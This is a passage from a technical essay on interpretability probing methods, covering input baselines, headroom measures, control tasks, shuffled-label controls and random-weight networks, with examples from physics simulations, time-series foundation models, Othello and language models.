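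Restricting O and restricting the predictors support different claims. With the first state as O, a score above 0.50 shows that the activations contain something about the frequency. But the score would also exceed 0.50 if the network merely copied its whole window into its activations, and a flexible enough probe would then reach the ceiling by doing the calculation itself. This is a realistic possibility for the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the input. Restricting O therefore shows which information the activations retain. To show that the network did some of the calculation, we must also restrict the predictors, and apply the same restriction to the baseline.

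This matters for interpreting Garg's results because most of the probes come from a set that includes boosted decision trees and small neural networks as well as linear regression. A high U from one of the more flexible probes shows that the information is in the activations, but gives much less evidence about whether the network or the probe did the calculation.

### Garg's results

Garg first tested the scheme on a problem where floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. Small transformers received 32 simulated studies of the same effect, each with an estimate and its sampling variance σ², and had to predict the true effect. The studies also had a hidden between-study variance τ². The correct weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so a good network has to infer τ² from the scatter of the estimates. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight, and O was the list of sampling variances.

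The largest network's probe had an R² of 0.64 on data like the training data and 0.40 on shifted data, in which sampling variance dominated. R² fell because the shifted data contained less information about τ². The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, a difference well within the variation between training runs, so it gave no sign that the representation had deteriorated. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here, because with linear probes the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The linear headroom fell by a similar proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

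U can stay steady even when the network predicts poorly on shifted data. On in-distribution data, the network's prediction error was about 3% above that of an ideal estimator that is given τ². On the shifted data, it was about twice the ideal estimator's error. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the network never receives τ², but the probe's score does not show how much.

The table gives this result beside several others. The Othello figures are accuracies and the rest are R².

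| Quantity and network | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight of the studies, familiar data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Total weight of the studies, shifted data | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Gene precision, scGPT, 10k human dataset | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Gene precision, scGPT, 20k donors dataset | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Othello board, black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 1 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
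| Othello board, mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| World places, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 1 (assumed) | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| New York City places, Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 1 (assumed) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| New York City places, Llama-2-7B | 0.33 | 1 (assumed) | 0.22 | −0.17 |

scGPT is a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. These measurements vary for biological reasons and also because the sequencing machine reads some cells more deeply than others. The target combines both sources of variation, much as the total weight combines σ² and τ², and O is the sequencing depth. The raw scores of 0.81 and 0.57 suggest that scGPT represents the target far better in one dataset than in the other. But depth alone gives 0.60 in the first and 0.13 in the second, and the network recovers a similar share of the headroom in both. Two further datasets, of breast and lung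 tumour cells, gave 28% and 47%.

The Othello case is the closest to physics. In this board game, each move also flips some of the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network on sequences of moves and claimed that it represents the board. The moves determine the board completely, just as a clean window can determine the energy, so there would be no headroom if O were the full list of moves. Garg instead limited O to who placed a disc on each square and when, without working out any flips, so only the effect of the flips remains above the floor.

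A linear probe on the activations classified squares as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, below the 80% that boosted trees reached from O. That comparison is slightly unfair to the linear probe, but linear regression on O still reached 76%, and adding the activations did not improve it. When the target was instead whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, an encoding due to Nanda and colleagues (2023), a linear probe on the same network reached 99%. Knowing whose turn it is converts one encoding into the other, so a linear probe may fail because it targets the wrong version of a quantity. The same could happen in physics with energy and amplitude.

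For place names, the floor comes from a class of predictors restricted in a different way. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) recovered the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models. Garg's O counts short character strings in each name, and these counts in principle contain the same information as the name. But the regression can learn geography only from the names in the probe's training set. The probe's scores for world coordinates are well above this floor. For New York City, the floor's 95% interval is 0.29 to 0.37, so the larger model's score of 0.36 is within the interval and the smaller model's score is below it. Borough names and street numbers could account for both scores.

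Garg also re-examined probes for whether a statement is true. On two datasets of number comparisons, wording alone predicted the answer with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so high probe scores on them mean little. But published probes trained on those datasets also scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where wording alone predicted the answer only at chance. For probes of language-model users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, no such test on different data separates the probe from the baseline. The published accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 all lie within the uncertainty of a baseline computed from the text of the conversation. Those conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, and Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

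### How far U can be trusted

The choice of O is a judgement, and U can depend heavily on it. A nonlinear probe for the black-and-white Othello board recovers 72% of the headroom if O contains only the square's position and the move number, but 45% if O also records who placed each disc. The choice hardly mattered in a chemistry example, where U for one orbital energy stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 across four increasingly detailed descriptions of a molecule. Garg recommends declaring O before looking at any probe score and, where no single choice is natural, reporting results for a series of increasingly detailed choices.

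U becomes unstable when the headroom is small. The probe for users' education scored about one percentage point below its floor of 0.97, which gave a U of −0.24. In such cases, Garg compares the raw scores instead.

Outside simulations, the floor and ceiling are estimates from fitted regressions, and underestimating either one inflates U. For a probe with an R² of 0.8, a true floor of 0.6 and a true ceiling of 1, U is 0.5. If the regression on O puts the floor at only 0.4, U comes out at 0.67. Using the correct floor but underestimating the ceiling as 0.9 also gives 0.67. Garg assumes a ceiling of 1 for the language models, which can lower a positive U but not raise it.

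For energy on clean simulated data, the ceiling is often known to be 1, so the floor is the main source of error. In the extreme case, the linear regression on x and v puts the floor at 0 instead of 1.

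## How strong should the regression on the inputs be?

An input baseline can be anything from a constant to a large neural network, and the choice can determine the result. The table gives the R² that different regressions would reach when predicting the energy or frequency of the block on the spring from a window of 63 noise-free positions 0.1 seconds apart. When the target is the energy, all blocks have the same frequency, ω = 2, and differ in amplitude and phase. When the target is the frequency, ω varies uniformly between π/4 and 5π/4, as in Kantamneni and colleagues' data, and the amplitude varies independently of it. The R² values come from the formulas for the block, not from an experiment.

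| What the regression receives | Energy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it predicts the mean of the target) | 0 | 0 |
| The 63 positions, in a linear regression | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, variance and maximum of the window | 1 | near 0 |
| Features a physicist would compute | 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| The 63 positions, in a nonlinear model | up to 1 | up to 1 |

A probe that loses to the mean of the target has learned weights that do not hold for new data.

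If a probe on the activations only matches a linear regression on the raw window, the network's layers have at most preserved the quantity. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran this baseline for forecasting models and simulated series in the preprint *Dynamical Parameters*. For the slope of a linear trend, the baseline and the probes both came close to the best possible score. For frequency, the baseline scored near zero, as the sign-reversal argument predicts, because turning a wave upside down doesn't change its frequency. For the rate at which a series returns to its mean, the baseline was at chance and the probes scored highly, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' processing makes this rate linearly accessible. That may take very little processing, because in the standard model of such a series the correlation between neighbouring readings determines the rate, and calculating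 that correlation requires little more than multiplying pairs of readings.

A probe for energy that only matches the mean, variance and maximum may, as before, reflect only the spread of the window.

A physicist would compute differences, squares, autocorrelations and the peak of the spectrum. To estimate the block's frequency, one can regress the average of each position's two neighbours on the position itself. The slope is cos(ωΔt), by the rule for three consecutive readings, and a linear regression of ω on the slope alone has an R² of 0.97.

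The spectrum measures how strongly the window matches a wave at each trial frequency, and its highest peak marks the dominant frequency. The usual algorithm tests only frequencies that complete a whole number of cycles in the window. For a window of 6.3 seconds, these are about 1 radian per second apart, so the peak can miss ω by up to 0.5. Even if the peak is always at the trial frequency nearest ω, R² is only about 0.90. Fitting a cosine at frequencies in between removes the rounding error and raises R² to 1. Without this step, a researcher could take a probe score of 0.95 as a sign that the network had found information that isn't in the window.

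The most demanding baseline is a nonlinear model, such as a small neural network or boosted decision trees, that learns to predict the target from the window. If the probe beats it, the activations contain more information about the target than this model learned to extract from the window, but the window may still determine the target. Such a model doesn't always beat well-chosen features. *StarEmbed* (2025), a benchmark for classifying stars of varying brightness, uses hand-crafted features as its baseline because earlier work found that recurrent neural networks came within 1 to 3% of them in either direction. The most useful feature is the star's period, computed with a spectral method for unevenly timed readings.

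For a claim that a network worked out energy or frequency, the comparison that matters most is with features a physicist would compute from the inputs. If a regression on those features scores as well as the probe, a few lines of algebra are enough to explain the probe's score.

### Matching the regression, the data and the tuning

A comparison can be unfair to either side. A linear regression on the raw window can lose to a network that only squares its inputs. A model trained from scratch on the window may be at a disadvantage because it has only a few hundred examples, whereas the network behind the probe was already trained on a lot of data.

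How much data the baseline should have depends on its purpose. To find out whether the window determines the quantity, and so how much headroom there is, a researcher should give the baseline as much data as possible, which is easy in most physics experiments because the simulator can produce another 100,000 trajectories. To find out whether the network has made the quantity easier to extract, the researcher should fit the probe and the baseline on the same training examples. It also helps to repeat both fits with half and a quarter of the examples. If the baseline is still improving quickly at the full number, more data might close the gap.

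The number of inputs also matters. The 63 positions have 2,016 squares and pairwise products. Energy is a weighted sum of these terms, but a regression on all of them may still predict it badly if there are only a few hundred trajectories. Using a few hand-picked features avoids this problem. One can also reduce the activations to as many components as the baseline has inputs, by keeping only the directions in which the activations vary most.

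Researchers should choose the ridge penalty for both regressions from the same list, using the same validation data. If they probe forty combinations of layer and position and keep the best, they should also select the baseline's features from a comparable set of options. They should test both regressions on the same held-out trajectories, so that an unusually easy test set raises both scores and much of its effect cancels in the difference.

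### The audit of Toto

Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, a preprint, carried out an unusually full comparison of this kind. They examined Toto, a transformer that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as the delay in answering requests or the use of disk space. They probed it for four labels:

- cadence, whether the system records readings at short or medium intervals;
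- metric type, whether the readings are a gauge, a rate or a distribution;
- domain, whether they come from an application, infrastructure or a database;
- cardinality, how many parallel measurements the series contains, in four ranges.

None of these is a physical quantity, but the same design would work for energy or period.

Mavani and colleagues split a benchmark of 2,807 series in five ways, each time with 500 series for training, 421 for validation and 422 for testing. They never divided a series between these sets. They took up to four windows of 1,024 readings from each series that was long enough. The probe was a logistic regression, the counterpart of linear regression for categories, on Toto's residual stream. They tried 39 combinations of layer and position and generally kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

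The simplest input baseline was a linear probe on six statistics of the last 64 readings: the mean, the standard deviation, the share of zeros, the mean and maximum absolute values, and the spread across parallel measurements. Four other models were trained on the whole window. Three were neural networks: a convolutional network, a small transformer, and a Fourier neural operator, which works on the window's frequency components. The fourth used boosted trees on 15 features, including summaries of the spectrum and the autocorrelation.

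Two further baselines used altered versions of Toto, one with entirely random weights and the other with its trained weights but with its 12 layers run in a shuffled order. A last control trained the probe on shuffled labels.

The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over the five splits. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

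| Label | Toto | Six statistics | Strongest raw-window model | Random weights | Shuffled layers | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.766 | 0.409 | 0.633 (Fourier) | 0.547 | 0.567 | 0.486 |
| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.498 (trees) | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.321 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.371 | 0.482 (trees) | 0.362 | 0.394 | 0.317 |
| Cardinality | 0.471 | 0.635 | 0.961 (Fourier) | 0.250 | 0.428 | 0.217 |

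Suppose Mavani and colleagues had run only the six-statistic probe.

For cadence, they would still have concluded that Toto's activations beat the input, but by 0.357 instead of 0.133. The six statistics scored even lower than the probe with shuffled labels, so beating them is no achievement. (A score this low doesn't require misleading statistics. With two classes, a classifier that always names the same one has a macro-F1 below 0.5.)

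For metric type, the conclusion would also have stood, with a gap of 0.198 instead of 0.047.

For domain, the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. Toto leads the six statistics by 0.113 but leads the boosted trees by only 0.002, and it beats the trees in only two of the five splits.

The six statistics already beat Toto on cardinality, though by much less than the Fourier model does. The neural baselines receive each parallel measurement in its own channel, with empty channels filled with zeros, so they can practically count the measurements. The probe on Toto read an average over the parallel measurements, which doesn't show how many there are. Mavani and colleagues name this averaging as one possible cause of Toto's low score, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the trees and the six statistics don't receive the count either and still did better than Toto.

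One strong model would not have been enough, because the Fourier model was the best of the four for cadence and cardinality but the worst for metric type and domain. If the Fourier model had been the only baseline, Toto would have seemed to lead by 0.103 on domain.

Domain is easier to read from the activations of trained Toto than from those of the versions with random weights and shuffled layers, by 0.122 and 0.090, so training did make a difference. But the boosted trees predict domain equally well from 15 features of the window, so a probe that beats the same probe on an untrained network doesn't necessarily beat a regression on the input.

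The comparison with the raw-window models is unequal, as Mavani and colleagues acknowledge. Those models are nonlinear, which favours them, but they learned from only 500 series, while Toto was pretrained. So a linear probe recovers cadence and metric type better from Toto than these models learned to from the window with this much data. More data might well close the gap of 0.047 for metric type. The audit could have tested this, because the cap of 500 left about 1,460 training series unused in each split. The tuning was also unequal. The probe was tuned over its 39 combinations, while each neural baseline had a single learning rate and was tuned only on when to stop training, and the trees were not tuned.

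Mavani and colleagues also probed a second model, MOMENT, and found that it beat its own random-weight version and the six statistics on cadence, metric type and domain, with scores of 0.632, 0.499 and 0.437. But they did not run raw-window models for it, and the six statistics covered only the last 8 of its 512 readings. The strongest raw-window models in the Toto comparison scored 0.633, 0.498 and 0.482 on the same splits. Their windows were twice as long as MOMENT's, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to think that MOMENT's activations offer more than the input does.

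For one numerical target, the burstiness of the next 64 readings, the six statistics were enough to rule out an advantage for the probe on Toto. Burstiness here means how far the most extreme reading lies from the typical level. The probe had an R² of 0.106, and the regression on the six statistics had 0.111.

### Period and frequency in time-series models

Researchers have probed general forecasting models for the period more often than for any other physical quantity. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell sine waves from constant series. They report that the two are linearly separable in MOMENT and that the separation emerges at particular layers. They did not run a classifier on the series themselves.

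According to the parameter ranges in the appendix, every plain sine wave had an amplitude of 50, a period of 128 readings and the same phase, so the waves differed only in their average level. The constant series have a variance of zero and the waves a variance of about 1,250, so a threshold on the variance would classify all of them correctly. Even a linear regression on the raw window would work, since it only has to detect one fixed curve. A figure caption mentions waves of varying frequency, but the variance threshold would work for those too. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a representation of periodicity from a sign that the series isn't flat. Adding a spectral peak to the baseline wouldn't help, because the task doesn't require finding the period. The same work also reports that adding the difference between the two classes' activations makes the models output waves, but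 this is evidence about whether the models use the representation, which an input baseline doesn't address.

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, try the harder task of recovering numerical parameters, such as trend slope and frequency, from MOMENT and Chronos, another forecasting model. They conclude that frequencies are among the hardest to recover linearly. However, they report only the probes' mean squared errors, without comparing them with an input baseline, an untrained network or even a prediction of the mean. Frequencies between 0 and 0.5 cycles per reading, if uniformly distributed, have a variance of 0.021, so a mean squared error of 0.02 would be barely better than predicting the mean, whereas the same error would be excellent for a parameter with a variance of 1.

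A spectral-peak baseline could also show whether the problem is the target. Pandey and colleagues built some of their series by summing several sine waves with random amplitudes and frequencies, but they do not say how they ordered the frequencies. If the order is random and the label is the frequency of the first wave, there is no way to tell from the series which wave is first. With two waves, no method could exceed an R² of 0.5. If a refined spectral peak also failed to predict the label, the problem would probably be the labels or the noise. If it succeeded, the problem would be the activations or the linear probe.

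We can work out the baseline for *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* from the design of its experiment. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) gave a small version of Chronos clean sine waves at whole-number frequencies from 2 to 250 hertz, in one-second windows of 512 readings. They then trained probes to decide whether a frequency was above or below a threshold. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all four blocks of the model's decoder, the part that produces the forecast. Probes trained on random labels learned nothing, and the researchers conclude from this that the probes are selective.

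They had no input baseline, although they used the spectral peak to measure the frequency of the model's output. The spectral peak of the input would give every frequency exactly, because each wave completes a whole number of cycles in the window. A classifier using that frequency would be 100% accurate, and only its threshold would need training. A linear classifier on the raw window would be close to chance, again by the sign-reversal argument. The model would therefore seem to add almost all of the accuracy above chance if the baseline were the linear classifier, but none if it were the spectral peak.

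With the spectral peak as a baseline, the probes' failures are more informative than their successes. The probes' accuracy fell sharply at some isolated frequencies, including 32 hertz. The model cuts its input into patches of 16 readings, and at 32 hertz one cycle fills exactly one patch, so all the patches are identical. Pagani and colleagues suggest that this causes much of the drop in accuracy. The input window still determines the frequency at 32 hertz, so the drop comes from the model or the probe.

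Yang and colleagues compare their frequency probes with an upper reference, the best estimate available to an observer who knows the form of the series, its noise, its phase and its scale. Across nine models, the probes' correlation with the true frequency was 0.49 to 0.80 times the observer's. For most other quantities, this ratio was above 0.95. Part of the shortfall on frequency may be due to the observer's extra knowledge. A refined spectral peak computed from the same 256 readings would not use that knowledge, so it would show how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

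Researchers can also start from the features and ask how much of a network's performance they explain. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), a preprint, used 63 features, many of them spectral, that clinicians and neuroscientists compute from recordings of brain activity. Linear probes recovered 90% of the features, counted across three models and five clinical tasks. Since every feature is a formula applied to the recording, recovering them can't show that the models go beyond the input.

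The second step is more informative. For each model and task, the preprint trained a simple classifier on the features whose removal from the activations made the model perform worse. On average, these classifiers recovered 79% of the model's advantage over a classifier that received random numbers. The share ranged from about 56% for detecting stress to 99% for detecting depression. However, random numbers are a weak baseline, which makes these shares larger. For example, if random numbers score 0.5, the features 0.8 and the model 0.9, the features recover 75% of the advantage. If the baseline is instead a few basic spectral measurements that score 0.7, the same features recover only 50%.

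## What do control tasks and shuffled labels rule out?

A probe with enough weights may score well because it has memorised its training examples rather than because of anything the network has done. Training the probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise.

### Hewitt and Liang's control task

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes for parts of speech and built a control for them. Each word in their data has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

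1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Words recur, so the memorised tags also apply to test sentences. If each occurrence of a word had its own random tag, no probe could do better than chance on new sentences, and the control could not measure memorisation.

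The table gives accuracies in percent for probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

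Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags. Adding a hidden layer raised its accuracy by 21.6 points on the random tags and by 0.1 on the real ones, so the improvement on the real task may come from the probe's greater capacity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

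A linear part-of-speech probe on ELMo's second contextual layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses the word as a shortcut for predicting its part of speech.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks that give each word a fixed, randomly chosen label. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best solution to the task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and the most common tag for any new word. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising these tags, since memorisation is part of knowing a language. They see no difference between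 a probe learning a task and extracting information, so they recommend using the most accurate probe.

Their defence of memorisation is less convincing for physics, because a probe that has memorised the energies of its training trajectories has not learned a relation that holds for new ones. But selectivity has another weakness here, because it measures a probe's capacity to memorise, not to calculate. Suppose the activations carry the position and velocity of the block on the spring, and the probe is a regression on these two numbers, their squares and their product. With so few weights, it can't memorise random labels for hundreds of trajectories, so it is highly selective, but it can still do all the squaring that energy requires.

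Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that control accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that gives GPT-2 the question as text, after a learned sequence of vectors, and reads the answer from the model's next-token prediction. They ran the control task on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
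|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell from one network to the other for all three methods, by 13 points for the linear probe and 67 for prompting, so the control does not measure only what a method can learn by itself. The large fall for prompting is not surprising, since that method runs through the whole network, but the ordinary probes only read the activations. Hewitt and Liang had already found a smaller difference between two layers of ELMo, where the same linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags from the first contextual layer and 65.2% from the second. A difference in selectivity between two networks may therefore mean no more than that words are easier to identify in one of them.

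### Shuffled labels for continuous quantities

For a continuous quantity such as energy, the usual control is to permute the true values among the examples. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a preprint on language models' estimates of a hidden process, permutes the labels in the training data, refits the probe with the same ridge penalty, and tests it on unshuffled data. The preprint on language models and simulated physical systems instead replaces the true values with random ones on the same scale. Permutation has the advantage of preserving the exact distribution of the values, including any rare large ones that could dominate a regression.

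Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, adapted selectivity to regression. They probed language models' activations for the coordinates and populations of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. They permuted the targets, trained the probe again, averaged the error over ten such runs, and calculated

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real targets) / (error on the permuted targets)

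A value of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the probe does no better than on permuted targets, and a negative value means it does worse. For coordinates, the linear probes clearly did better than on permuted targets, with error reductions of 0.35 to 0.56, but predictions in this task were still typically wrong by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

If the error is the mean squared error and the control probe learns to predict the mean, the error reduction equals R². But a probe that overfits the permuted targets does worse than the mean, which inflates the error reduction. Suppose the squared error is 0.9 times the variance on the real targets and 1.5 times the variance on the permuted ones. R² is then 0.1, but the error reduction is 0.4. In Liétard and colleagues' experiments, for example, GPT-2's linear probe for countries' populations had the highest error reduction of the six models (0.37)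 even though its error on the real populations was the largest, because its error on the permuted ones was even larger. Subtracting a negative control R² from the probe's R² inflates selectivity in the same way, so reporting the two scores separately is safer.

### Twenty trajectories are not 640 examples

Suppose an experiment has 20 frictionless trajectories of 32 time steps each. That gives 640 labeled activation vectors but only 20 different energies, because energy is constant along each trajectory. A researcher can permute the 640 labels individually or use a trajectory-level shuffle, which gives each whole trajectory the energy of another.

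The trajectory-level shuffle is closer to Hewitt and Liang's control, with trajectories in place of words. It can also expose a careless train-test split that lets a probe score well by recognising trajectories from its training data. With thousands of activation components and only 20 trajectories, a linear probe may well be able to do this, and its R² on the false energies will then be close to 1. If the researcher permutes the 640 labels individually, recognising the trajectory no longer helps, so the control scores about zero and doesn't reveal the leak.

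The choice matters just as much when a researcher searches the activations for a single component that correlates with energy. With enough components, some will correlate strongly by chance. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, give a genetics example in which a standard method selected 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people. The fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. They point out that one can't call such a fit impressive before comparing it with the best fit that unrelated data would give.

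The largest chance correlation is easy to calculate when the components are independent. For n independent pairs of values from two unrelated, normally distributed variables, the squared correlation follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2 (*Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models*, 2017). The calculation for 5,000 components then has three steps.

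1. With n = 20, the probability that a given component has a correlation above 0.75 in size is about 0.00014.
2. The probability that at least one of 5,000 components does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00014)^5000, or about one half. The median of the largest correlation is therefore about 0.75.
3. With n = 640, the same calculation gives a median of about 0.15.

In terms of variance explained, the best of the 5,000 unrelated components would account for 56% with 20 independent values and 2% with 640.

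Whether to count 20 or 640 independent values also depends on the components. If a component is constant within each trajectory, as energy is, only 20 of its 640 values are independent, and the median of the largest correlation is 0.75. If it varies independently from step to step, the median is 0.15. If half of its variance lies between trajectories and half within them, the median is about 0.55.

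A control that draws a new random value at every time step gives a correlation of about 0.15 in all three cases, because the random values are independent. A component with a correlation of 0.6 with energy would easily exceed that, but if the components are constant within trajectories, a control that draws one random value per trajectory would usually give a correlation higher than 0.6. The trajectory-level shuffle is therefore the fair control, since it keeps the false labels constant within each trajectory, as the true ones are.

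Real activation components are correlated, so 5,000 of them amount to fewer independent ones. But even with 500 independent components and 20 trajectories, the median is still about 0.66. Simulating more trajectories lowers it much more. With 640 separate trajectories, the median falls to 0.15, even when the components are constant within each one.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), a preprint on attention in language models, calls this kind of overcounting pseudoreplication. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* warns that slow drift in a recording can produce apparently significant "nonsense correlations" with unrelated signals. One remedy is the session permutation used in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*. This test checks whether neural activity predicts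 behaviour in the same session better than behaviour in another session, and it doesn't assume that trials within a session are independent.

Testing on whole held-out trajectories removes the bias from chance correlations, but the score still varies a lot when there are few trajectories. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a preprint on models of brain recordings, gives an example. It shuffles diagnoses by participant, because a diagnosis belongs to a participant just as energy belongs to a trajectory. A probe that distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.67. Shuffled labels averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and about 9 of the 100 shuffles scored at least as well as the real labels. Comparing the probe's score only with the shuffled average would therefore overstate its success.

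### What the shuffle should preserve

Shuffling labels by whole trajectory suits only some questions. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), a preprint, probes for binding pockets in proteins, with labels that mark which amino acids line a pocket. It permutes the labels within each protein, so that every protein keeps its own share of positive labels. Permuting within a trajectory would be useless for energy, because it would only swap identical values.

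The same preprint applies each permutation to all layers at once. This is worth copying if the researcher reports only the best layer, because that layer's score can then be compared with the best control score across the layers.

For quantities that change over time, a trajectory-level shuffle should keep each value at its original time step. The preprint *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) does this for small networks that process sequences of brackets. The target is nesting depth, the number of brackets still open at each position. Depth starts low in every sequence, so position alone predicts it with an accuracy of 0.242, compared with 0.091 for guessing uniformly among the 11 depths. Jiang gave each sequence the depths of another, and the control probes scored between 0.2415 and 0.2432. The control thus measures how well a probe can do by using position alone. The same would apply to the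 energy of a damped oscillator, which falls over time in every trajectory, so the time step alone explains part of its variance.

In the preprint *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a language model's written-out reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model answers directly. Their probes predicted which of these activations would produce the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well just by estimating position. The paper includes two controls for this. One gave all activations at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffled the true labels among activations at the same position.

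For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836, where chance is 0.5. Control probes scored 0.615 with a random label for each position and 0.552 with labels shuffled within positions. Probes can therefore read position from the activations, but position explains only a small part of the real probes' success.

### Quantities that the input already determines

Control tasks and shuffled labels can show that a probe has memorised its examples, exploited leakage between the training and test data, or benefited from a search over many components. They don't test whether the probe has recovered something that anyone could compute from the input, because the activations are a function of the input and shuffling the labels breaks the quantity's relation to both.

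For blocks on springs that share one frequency, the regression of energy on x² and v² passes the shuffled-label control without using a network. Its R² falls from 1 to about 0 when the energies are shuffled. Pagani and colleagues' frequency probes and Mavani and colleagues' domain probe also do better on the real labels than on random ones, but features computed from the input predict both quantities about as well as the probes do.

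In Jiang's bracket experiment, the real probes reached an accuracy of 1.000 for nesting depth, against 0.242 for the control, so their selectivity was about as high as it could be. But Jiang points out that depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, which makes it easy to read from any activations that contain these counts.

Researchers nevertheless often take high selectivity as evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that it indicates the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". For a quantity that can be computed from the input, this may be true, but it would also be true of the input itself. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, a paper on brain recordings, is more careful. It recommends permutation tests as strong support for the claim that a neuron's activity varies with some quantity, but says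 that identifying what the activity represents is harder and has no easy solution.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a preprint that probes language models reading short stories, uses both kinds of control. It trains one probe on shuffled labels and another on counts of short character strings from the story instead of the model's activations. The preprint describes the two as complementary. The shuffled labels test whether the probe depends on a real association between activations and labels, and the string counts show how much of that association is available from the text itself.

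## What does probing an untrained network show?

Another control removes only the training. A researcher builds the same network with random weights, runs the same windows through it and fits the same kind of probe to its activations. Mavani and colleagues did this with Toto, and *RigidBench* does it with a video model. If both probes score equally, training can't be the reason for the trained network's score. The scores are often close because random layers can help a linear probe, as Alain and Bengio saw with handwritten digits.

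### Squares and products from random weights

Suppose all blocks on springs have the same frequency, and write a block's state as the pair (ωx, v), so that the energy is half the squared length of the pair. A linear regression on this pair explains none of the variance in energy. Now pass the pair through a layer in which each unit has its own random weights a and b and computes

max(0, aωx + bv)

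This nonlinearity, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so each unit is zero for half of the directions in which the pair can point and grows in proportion to the pair's length in the other half. If there are many units and their weights are spread evenly over all directions, the units' average output is proportional to √E. When energies are spread evenly from 0 to 1 joule, a linear regression of E on this average alone has an R² of 0.96.

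Random thresholds let a linear probe construct squares. For any number u between −1 and 1, u² is exactly twice the average of max(0, u − t) + max(0, −u − t) over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. Products follow from squares, since xv = ¼(x + v)² − ¼(x − v)². A linear probe on a wide random layer can therefore construct the energy, or the products of neighbouring positions that approximate it, by choosing a weight for each unit, even though the layer has learned nothing about springs.

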